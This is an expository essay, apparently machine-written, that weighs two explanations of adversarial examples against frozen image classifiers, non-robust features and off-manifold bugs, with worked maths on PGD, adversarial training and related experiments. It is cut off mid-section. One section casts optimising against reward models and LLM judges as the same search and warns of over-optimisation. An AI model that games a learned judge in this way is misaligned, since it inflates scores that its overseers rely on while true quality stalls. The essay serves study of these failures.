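# Non-robust features or off-manifold bugs: why searching against a frozen classifier finds adversarial inputs

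## Searching against a frozen classifier, and two explanations of what it finds

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a trained machine-learning model scores in a way people would call plainly wrong. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives the example of a cat photograph. After a change to the pixels too small to notice, a standard image classifier labels it "guacamole" with high probability.

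Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the practice of searching for inputs that fool a classifier back to 2004, when researchers got past spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. The name "adversarial examples" came about ten years later, after others found that deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition, fail under changes that a person cannot see. Researchers still dispute why these networks fail. One explanation is that the search alters patterns that predict the label but that people cannot perceive. The other is that the search moves to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where training did not constrain the model's output.

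### Search with the weights held fixed

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For an image, the input $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers. The output also depends on the weights $\theta$, a second and usually much longer list of numbers learned during training.

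The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the output for $x$ fits the label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples by adjusting the weights in small steps. The direction of each step is determined by the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

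The same calculus works for the input. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, lists the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, put the two optimisation problems next to each other:

$$\text{training:}\ \min_{\theta} L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{search:}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

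The classifier is frozen, so $\theta$ is constant and the search varies only the perturbation $\delta$ within an allowed set $\Delta$. To find an input classified as a particular wrong class $t$, a targeted search minimises the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$.

The set $\Delta$ usually contains every perturbation whose size in a chosen norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$; under the $L_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$, which lets each value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale used in stored images.

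The lecture notes use a linear model, whose output is $w \cdot x$, to explain why such a small perturbation is enough. If each $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$, every term adds to the output, which rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose that all 3,072 weights have size 0.1. The output then rises by about 9.6, whereas random noise of the same strength typically moves it by less than 0.2, because the terms mostly cancel. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, so the same arithmetic applies within each linear region. It shows that a search can change the output far more than noise of equal size, but not why the weights point where they do. The two explanations differ on that question.

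### Projected gradient descent, step by step

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step often fails to reach an adversarial input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be using only gradients. A PGD run towards a chosen class goes as follows.

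1. Start from the natural image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the target class at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers that loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
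5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds or until the loss stops falling.

For a search that only wants the correct label $y$ to fail, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. With a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten rounds, a pixel value that starts at level 100 can reach 108 in four rounds. If the gradient still points upwards after that, the projection holds the value at 108; if the sign turns, the value starts back down. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ and stops.

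PGD is also the inner part of the best-known defence. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training problem with

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, PGD finds perturbations that increase the classifier's loss under its current weights. The training step then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. Once training ends, the weights are frozen again, and anyone can search against the classifier as before.

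### Starting from noise

A search can also omit the natural image and the budget. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe this version as gradient ascent on $\ln p(c \mid x)$, the log-probability of a class $c$, starting from an image of uniformly random pixels. The projection only keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search ends when the classifier gives class $c$ more than 90% probability. For CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors, they replace the class probability with the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the caption's.

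When the search can make only small changes to an image, the correct label is known beforehand. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after each pixel value changes by up to eight levels, so any other label is an error. An image grown from noise has no original label to compare against. If the result looks like static, a high score for "cat" is wrong, but the search could also produce a recognisable cat, and then the score would be right. Unlike a search within a small budget, a search from noise therefore shows which of the classifier's high-scoring inputs are easiest to reach.

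### The feature account

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this account its precise form. Take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in $\Delta$:

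$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails the robust condition. It predicts the label on natural data, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. According to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), such features generally look like noise to people when isolated.

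A pattern can be reliable even when people can't see it. In an invented example, every cat picture contains a fixed speckle pattern across its 3,072 values at a strength of 0.01, and every dog picture contains the pattern's negative. Independent noise ten times as strong hides both from people. But a classifier that multiplies each value by the pattern's sign and averages the results reduces the noise to about 0.002 while the signal stays at 0.01, so it almost never errs. Shifting each value by 0.02 in the direction of the pattern's sign, about five brightness levels, turns the dog pattern into the cat pattern.

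Ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from using such a pattern, since using any pattern that predicts the label can lower the loss. On this account, adversarial examples are a by-product of learning the data well. The account also explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool a separately trained one. If the pattern is in the data, two models trained on similar data are both likely to learn it.

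The definition of a non-robust feature includes a budget that limits the size of $\delta$. Without that limit, every feature is non-robust, because a large enough change can turn an image of any cat into an image of a dog. To apply the account to images grown from noise, we have to keep the small-budget definition and ask whether those images contain many of the features that meet it.

### The off-manifold account

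Almost every possible list of 3,072 pixel values looks like static. Photographs occupy a thin region of the space of such lists, called the data manifold, and most of the variation among them lies along a few directions. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. Each image shows a letter from A to J, and the letter, its font and a few settings for position, shear, size and rotation determine all 784 pixels.

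Training checks the classifier's output only near this region. On the off-manifold account, the output elsewhere depends arbitrarily on the random starting weights and the path training took, and search succeeds by leaving the region and finding inputs where the output happens to favour the wrong class.

If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight is always multiplied by zero and never affects the loss, so training leaves the weight at its random initial value. When a new image lights that pixel, the random weight affects the output. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) treats the general case of data that lie in a linear subspace. Each training step moves a first-layer weight vector only along that subspace, so the part of the vector perpendicular to it keeps its initial value. The essay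 *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the result to a hastily written program that passes its test suite but has bugs wherever the tests did not reach. It then raises the objection that adversarial examples often transfer between models, whereas separately written bad programs would not be expected to share their bugs.

### Five tests

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, frame the dispute as a choice between two worlds and argue that a relabelling test can distinguish them. The test trains a new model on adversarial examples labelled with their target classes, so that images people see as dogs are labelled "cat", and then tests it on ordinary photographs. If the perturbations only exploit a quirk of the attacked model, the new model learns that quirk, which doesn't help it classify natural images. If they carry real cat features, the new model learns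 something about cats. A stricter version assigns targets by a fixed rule, giving each class the label of the next. The visible content then consistently indicates the wrong class, so a model that learned from it would fail on ordinary photographs.

Two of the other tests need a little machinery. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure agreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained by the same recipe from different random starts. They compare the group's average output before and after the perturbation, and divide the change by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the group treats the perturbed dog much as it treats a real cat, and a value near 0 that the attacked model is alone in its error. To confine a search to typical inputs, Stutz and colleagues use a decoder, a network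 that turns a short code $z$ into a realistic image, and search over the code:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\left(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta), y\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The true class must stay the same as the input changes. A handwritten 5 moved far enough along the manifold becomes a 6, and a classifier that labels it "6" is correct.

| Test | If search changes non-robust features | If search exploits arbitrary output off the manifold |
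|---|---|---|
| Transfer between separately trained models | Common, and often to the same wrong class | Rare, unless the models share habits of extrapolation |
| Relabelling test | The new model beats chance on ordinary images | The new model does no better than chance, or worse under the fixed rule |
| Direction of the perturbation relative to the manifold | Partly along directions that separate the classes in natural data | Close to a right angle |
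| Agreement within an ensemble | The whole group shifts towards the target class | The group keeps the original label |
| Confining search to typical inputs | Fewer errors; hidden patterns still cause some, and other models share them | Nearly all the errors vanish, apart from ordinary test mistakes |

Of these tests, relabelling best separates the two accounts, because a new model cannot learn anything that generalises from the quirks of another model. Transfer is weaker evidence, since two networks of similar design might extrapolate in similar ways for reasons unrelated to any pattern in the data. The ensemble test is a graded form of the transfer test, so a result on one should not count as independent support for a result on the other. Confinement is mainly of practical interest, because both accounts imply fewer errors, though they differ over what remains.

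### Where the accounts overlap

"Bug" describes the cause of an error, while "off-manifold" describes where an input lies. An error is a bug if it comes from a peculiarity of one trained model, with no predictive pattern behind it. In the speckle example, PGD adds a cat's speckle to a photograph of a dog. The speckle is a real predictor of cats, so the error comes from a feature. The input is also off the manifold, because no natural picture combines a dog's shape with a cat's speckle. Bugs can also occur on the manifold. For example, a classifier that has memorised a mislabelled training photograph may misclassify similar natural photographs.

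A single perturbation can combine non-robust features and off-manifold bugs. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the gradient as the sum of a feature component along the manifold and a random component pointing off it, and PGD follows both. Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out bugs, since they state that their findings leave room for other causes.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature makes the two explanations even harder to separate. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs features that combine a useful robust part with a useless non-robust part. For example, such a feature could add a large multiple of an always-black pixel to a measure of how cat-like the ears are. On real data the pixel is zero, so the sum equals the ear measure and is useful, but a small change to the pixel reverses it. The feature meets the definition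 of a non-robust feature even though the part under attack predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point and respond with the relabelling test, which such a feature would fail.

### Why it matters for learned judges

Engineers now use trained models as optimisation targets as well as to label inputs. A CLIP scorer can guide an image generator, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer can guide a language model, and a second language model can grade the output of the first. When the scoring model is fixed, improving a system's score is the same search problem as searching against a frozen classifier. For this reason, Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The risk is over-optimisation, in which the score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

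The two explanations imply different precautions. If a judge fails because it learned real but unwanted patterns, such as longer answers tending to win in the human comparisons, then several judges trained on those comparisons will probably share the weakness. Their agreement on a high score is then little evidence that the output is good, and training on more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern. If the judge instead fails because search has left the region its training data covered, disagreement among several judges is a useful warning sign, and a penalty for straying from typical outputs should remove most of the trouble.

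Searches against reward models and language-model graders usually sample many texts and keep or reinforce the ones that score well. Unlike PGD in a small box, they usually have no limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance from a known original, so in this respect they are closer to the search from noise than to the search that produced the speckled cat.

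## 2013 to 2018: the case that classifiers are arbitrary off the data manifold

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the average perturbation was less than two brightness levels.

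The same networks made few mistakes on new test images, so the misclassified inputs had to be very rare and yet close to almost every ordinary image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these inputs form low-probability "pockets", spread as densely as the rational numbers among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned the analogy into a classifier that labels an irrational number by its sign and a rational number by the opposite of its sign. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the test error is zero, but every number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the analogy gives no reason why training would produce such a strange rule. The analogy also did not place the pockets off the data manifold. That idea developed over the next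 few years, partly in reaction to a simpler explanation.

### Linearity as a rival explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had attributed the pockets to the networks being highly non-linear. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the networks are too linear, so tiny changes to many pixels add up as they do in a linear model, and a simple attack should be enough. They tested the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. A maxout network, which is made of piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also moved one image along the attack direction and recorded the output at each distance. The wrong label held over a long continuous range, which is hard to reconcile with small pockets.

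Tanay and Griffin thought the arithmetic was misleading because the ordinary output $w \cdot x$ grows with the number of pixels just as the effect of the perturbation does, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The perturbations needed to make it misclassify 99% of the digits looked equally strong at both sizes. They also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier puts its weight on the right half, so an attack has to turn black into white or white into black, which a person would also say changes the class.

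*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the premise that networks behave linearly around a single image. It found where a network's linear pieces begin and end along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and attack directions crossed more than random directions did, so this linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples.

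Part of the linear view still holds as a claim about extrapolation. A linear function keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, so a roughly linear network can be most confident far from its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with images of pure random noise. Their MNIST network gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A purely linear classifier did so on 59.8%, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose output fades with distance from a set of stored centres, never did. They concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on a very thin manifold around the training data. This conclusion, which appears in an appendix to the paper that proposed the rival linear explanation, is close to the later off-manifold account.

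### Unrecognisable images, classified with confidence

Random noise was an easy way to leave the manifold. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the images that a frozen classifier scores highest, without starting from a natural image. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-scoring image found so far for each class, picks one at random, mutates it, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the mutated image scores higher.

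When each pixel mutated separately, the search needed fewer than 50 generations to produce static that an MNIST network classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image scoring 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that generate regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes. The median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and people still couldn't recognise most of the images. Gradient ascent on the pixels produced a third kind of image, which was also mostly unrecognisable and was classified with 99.99% confidence.

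They explain this by the size of the region a classifier assigns to each class. A classifier learns only to separate the classes, but in doing so it divides up the whole input space. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A point inside that region and far from any boundary gets a high score even if it is also far from every photograph.

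Retraining fits this explanation, at least on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as an eleventh class, retrained, and searched again. After fifteen rounds, the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Correcting the output in one region away from the data evidently left many others uncorrected. On ImageNet, however, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had learned the general look of images generated by formulas, and it rejected 45 of 70 recognisable ones that people had evolved by choosing which images to breed.

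Other observations in the same work support the features explanation. The image that scored highest for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of the animal. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the score slightly. A second ImageNet network, identical except for its random initialization, gave the same top label as the first to 64.4% of the evolved images, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Yet both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6.1% of the images. The search seems to have found patterns that both networks had learned, then tuned them to the peculiarities of one. Researchers have since repeated the search from noise on much stronger models.

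### Boundaries that tilt where the data do not vary

Nguyen's images lie far from the data, but an ordinary adversarial example is very close to a photograph. Tanay and Griffin explain the close ones geometrically. If the data manifold were a flat sheet of paper in a room, with one class on the left half and the other on the right, a classifier's boundary would be a board that cuts through the sheet along the middle line. When the board stands upright, points far from the middle line are also far from the board. If the board leans until it almost lies on the paper, it still separates the classes perfectly, but every point on the paper now has the board just above or below it.

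For a linear classifier the cost of leaning can be worked out exactly. Let $\theta_c$ be the angle at which the classifier already leans along some direction, and tilt it by a further $\theta$. If the data do not vary at all in that direction, the score of every data point changes by the same positive factor:

$$d_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{\cos(\theta_c + \theta)}{\cos \theta_c}\, d_{\text{old}}(x)$$

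If the data has no variance in the tilting direction, no label changes as long as the total angle stays under 90°, because no score changes sign. If the variance is small, few labels change. For example, when it is one-millionth of the variance in the other direction, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

A harmless tilt can exist without training producing it. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, linear classifiers with an adjustable penalty on large weights, to separate 3s from 7s. With a strong penalty, the weights pointed almost exactly along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. As they relaxed the penalty, the weights turned until they were about 83° away from that direction. By then the classifier was overfitting, as its training error approached zero while its test error rose. Its adversarial perturbations had also become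 fine, meaningless-looking noise, much like those that fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin proposed that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of this tilting. The support vector machines tilted along directions in which the data vary very little, but never along directions in which the data do not vary at all.

### Weights that training never touches

Gradient descent can leave a linear model tilted even along completely flat directions. To see how, suppose that every input has 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image, but that all the data vary along the first one and the other 3,071 are always zero. The label $y$ is $+1$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, so the intended boundary is $x_1 = 0$. The model computes $w \cdot x$, and training lowers the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$, the two-class form of the cross-entropy. The gradient for a single weight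 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{y\, x_i}{1 + e^{\,y\, w \cdot x}}$$

This is zero for every coordinate after the first, so those weights keep their random starting values, like the weight on an always-black pixel.

Say that those starting values have random signs and sizes of about 1, and that $w_1$ also ends up near 1. On the data the output is just $w_1 x_1$, so the model classifies every point correctly. Now take a point with $x_1 = 1$, at distance 1 from the intended boundary. Its distance from the actual boundary, where $w \cdot x = 0$, is

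$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.018$$

The shortest step across the decision boundary changes each coordinate by 1/3,072, about a twelfth of one brightness level. The step is nearly perpendicular (89°) to the line on which the data lie.

The size of the effect depends on the starting weights and on how far training raises $w_1$. If training raised $w_1$ to 10, the distance would be 0.18. If the weights started at about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, closer to common practice, and $w_1$ again ended near 1, the distance would be 0.71 and the point would be fairly safe. A penalty on large weights would shrink the unused ones to zero, which fits the behaviour of Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines. The example proves that arbitrary off-manifold output can arise from ordinary training, but finding out how much of it a real network has requires experiments.

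The distance also depends on the number of unused coordinates. With 99 of them instead of 3,071, it would be 0.1 instead of 0.018. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) centres its explanation on this number, the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. To withstand every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has the full dimension of the input space however low-dimensional the manifold is, but the training data cover only its core.

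Adversarial training is meant to fill the tube with examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some simple settings this takes far more data than a nearest-neighbour classifier needs. Such a classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its output away from the data is never arbitrary. They also prove that the boundary that best resists $L_\infty$ perturbations can lie very close to the data in the $L_2$ norm, so training against perturbations bounded in one norm may leave a network vulnerable to those bounded in another. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) addresses the shape of a real network's boundary inside the tube.

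### The trouble with transfer

A second linear model, trained on the same one-coordinate data from a different random start, has weights on the 3,071 unused coordinates that are independent of the first model's. The perturbation that lowers the first model's output by 1 changes the second model's output by about 0.018, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it, because the products of independent weights mostly cancel. An attack on one model should therefore have almost no effect on the other.

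Real attacks do transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced them. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. Minimal perturbations made for one network caused only 5.9% errors on a network trained on the other half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of the new strength. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions had a 91.1% error rate under an attack designed against all twelve networks, and still 87.9% under an attack designed against just one, which is far from what the worked example predicts.

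A defender of the off-manifold account can answer that different networks extrapolate in similar ways. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that every network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier changes little from one training sample to another. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. Among the examples that the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Shared linear behaviour therefore seems to explain some of the transfer, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that it does not explain all of it.

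Tilting offers another answer. Two networks trained on the same images may overfit the same accidental patterns and so tilt in the same low-variance directions. This fits the split-MNIST experiment, where the enlarged perturbations fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half of the data on 98% of images, but fooled the network trained on the other half on only 43%. It leaves the 43% unexplained, though. If a faint direction separates the classes in both halves, it is a non-robust feature rather than an accident of the sample, and the tilting explanation becomes the feature account.

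### Do attacks leave the manifold?

Stutz and colleagues measured how far adversarial images lie from the data manifold. They ran PGD against classifiers trained on their synthetic letters, whose manifold they knew, and found that the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial image was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore the full length of the perturbation, as it would be if the attack had moved perpendicular to the manifold. For EMNIST, a collection of real handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat patch through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

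This evidence is weaker than it looks. An image of a handwritten character has 784 pixels, and a perturbation in a random direction would already have 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional patch, so almost any perturbation would look nearly perpendicular to the patch. On the synthetic letters, Stutz and colleagues also held the letter and font fixed when they searched for the nearest point on the manifold. A perturbation that moved an A towards a B would therefore have counted as leaving it.

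When Stutz and colleagues confined the search to images that a decoder can produce, adversarial examples still existed but were much harder to find. The changes were also meaningful to a person, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover. They argue that these examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind a classifier makes when it has too little training data, and that training on them improves accuracy on normal test images.

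Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a cleaner version of the comparison. Each image shows a curve drawn by a known program, and the label is whether the curve crosses itself. The program can recompute the true label after any change to the curve's parameters, so there is no need to assume that a small change preserves it. They trained a standard network on 66 million such images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. A PGD search over the pixels cut the accuracy to 12.86% with a perturbation that is very hard to see. A search over the curve's parameters cut it only to 94.8%, even at the most damaging of nine strengths. The remaining errors tended to involve curves that nearly or barely cross themselves, which people also find hard.

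The off-manifold account explains almost all of the vulnerability for images like these. But a computer-drawn curve is unlikely to contain faint patterns that happen to predict the label, whereas photographs could contain many. The experiment shows that off-manifold errors alone can make an accurate classifier almost completely vulnerable, but not what share of attacks on photographs work that way. Kindermans and Staats say their results do not explicitly contradict the feature account of Ilyas and colleagues.

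### Errors on the manifold itself

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (titled *Adversarial Spheres* in its workshop version), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used data whose manifold is known exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and its label identifies the sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

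They then ran PGD with an unusual projection that rescaled the point to its original length after each step. This kept the search on the sphere, so the true label never changed, but the search still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions.

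Part of the reason is the shape of high-dimensional spheres, on which nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose that a classifier's errors all sit in one cap around a pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. In 500 dimensions a cap with just 1% of the surface already reaches most of the way to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d(E)$ to the nearest error obeys

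$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an accuracy of 99% and 500 dimensions, that comes to roughly 0.1. On this dataset, nearby errors follow from having any appreciable error rate at all.

The result refutes the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. It is weaker evidence against the underlying idea that a classifier's output is arbitrary wherever training did not constrain it. Fifty million training points are sparse on a 499-dimensional surface, so a point can lie on the manifold and still be far from every training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make this objection, describing the spheres as under-sampled. They add that adversarial examples exist off the manifold even where it is properly sampled and perfectly classified.

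A simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres supports the objection. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could see exactly where it was wrong. When trained on fresh data at every step, it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on a fixed set of one million points, it got well over half of the 500 axes wrong, but its estimated error rate stayed below one in ten billion because the mistakes along different axes cancel for a typical point. The spheres are the same in every direction, so giving some axes too much weight is an accident of training, and the resulting errors are bugs that lie on the manifold.

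The theorem doesn't carry over directly to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were at an average distance of only 1.3, which is closer than the test error alone requires.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of search on real images, using ordinary PGD on the pixels and PGD on the code of a generative network that stands in for the manifold. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

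| Dataset | Training | PGD on pixels | PGD on the generator's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against ordinarily trained networks, the on-manifold search was stronger only on CIFAR-10, and by just two points. The large gaps were for adversarially trained networks, which had learned to resist small pixel changes but had little protection against other kinds of change. Conversely, a CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues trained on images from the generator search kept only 3.21% accuracy under ordinary PGD, so training on the manifold did not make it robust off the manifold.

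These figures probably overstate how bad on-manifold errors are. The generator search has no pixel budget, so an image can change a lot, and nobody recomputed the true label, which Kindermans and Staats were able to do. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a test with a pixel budget on CIFAR-10, confining PGD to 500 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when PGD used the 500 directions in which the photographs vary most, 22% when it used the 500 in which they vary least, and about 5% when it was unrestricted. The directions of greatest variation are only a rough stand-in for the manifold, since moving along one can still produce an image that no camera would take. But if the errors were purely off-manifold, one would expect the least-varying directions to do the most damage, and they did less.

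### Returning inputs to the manifold

If attacks work by leaving the manifold, putting the input back on it before classification should undo them. Several groups therefore trained a generative network to imitate the data, replaced each incoming image with the closest one the network could produce, and classified the replacement. These defences had a poor record, and attackers broke the best known of them.

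Their failure is only weak evidence against the off-manifold account. Kindermans and Staats attribute it to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold from natural images. The generative network is also a frozen model with errors of its own, and a search can target it and the classifier together. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into a related difficulty in 2014, when they attacked a generative model of MNIST digits that could also classify them. The model misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial images.

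Kindermans and Staats tried widening the manifold instead. They added random noise to their training images so that the training data covered the region around each curve. This raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The method works less well on larger images. Accuracy fell to 88.52% when they doubled the width and height and scaled the attack to match, and earlier trials of noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had brought much smaller gains. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, and they do not expect training data to always cover it.

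## 2019: experiments showing that small perturbations carry predictive features

By 2018 the off-manifold account could explain why an accurate classifier is vulnerable, but not why a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained on different images. In May 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the perturbation contains patterns that really do predict the wrong class, and that both networks learned these patterns from the data. To test this, they built four altered training sets and trained ordinary networks on each.

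### Useful, robust and non-robust features

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature $f$ useful if its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}_{D}[y \cdot f(x)]$, is above zero on the natural data distribution $D$, and robustly useful if the correlation stays above zero under the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful feature is non-robust if its worst-case correlation is negative, which means that an attacker within the budget can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

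A classifier in this framework takes the sign of a weighted sum of features plus a bias, $C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\right)$. In a deep network, the features are the activations of the penultimate layer, which the last layer combines linearly.

Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements. The first averages $+1$ in the positive class and $-1$ in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 and 40, so it checks the sign of $x_1 + 40x_2$. In the positive class this score has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time.

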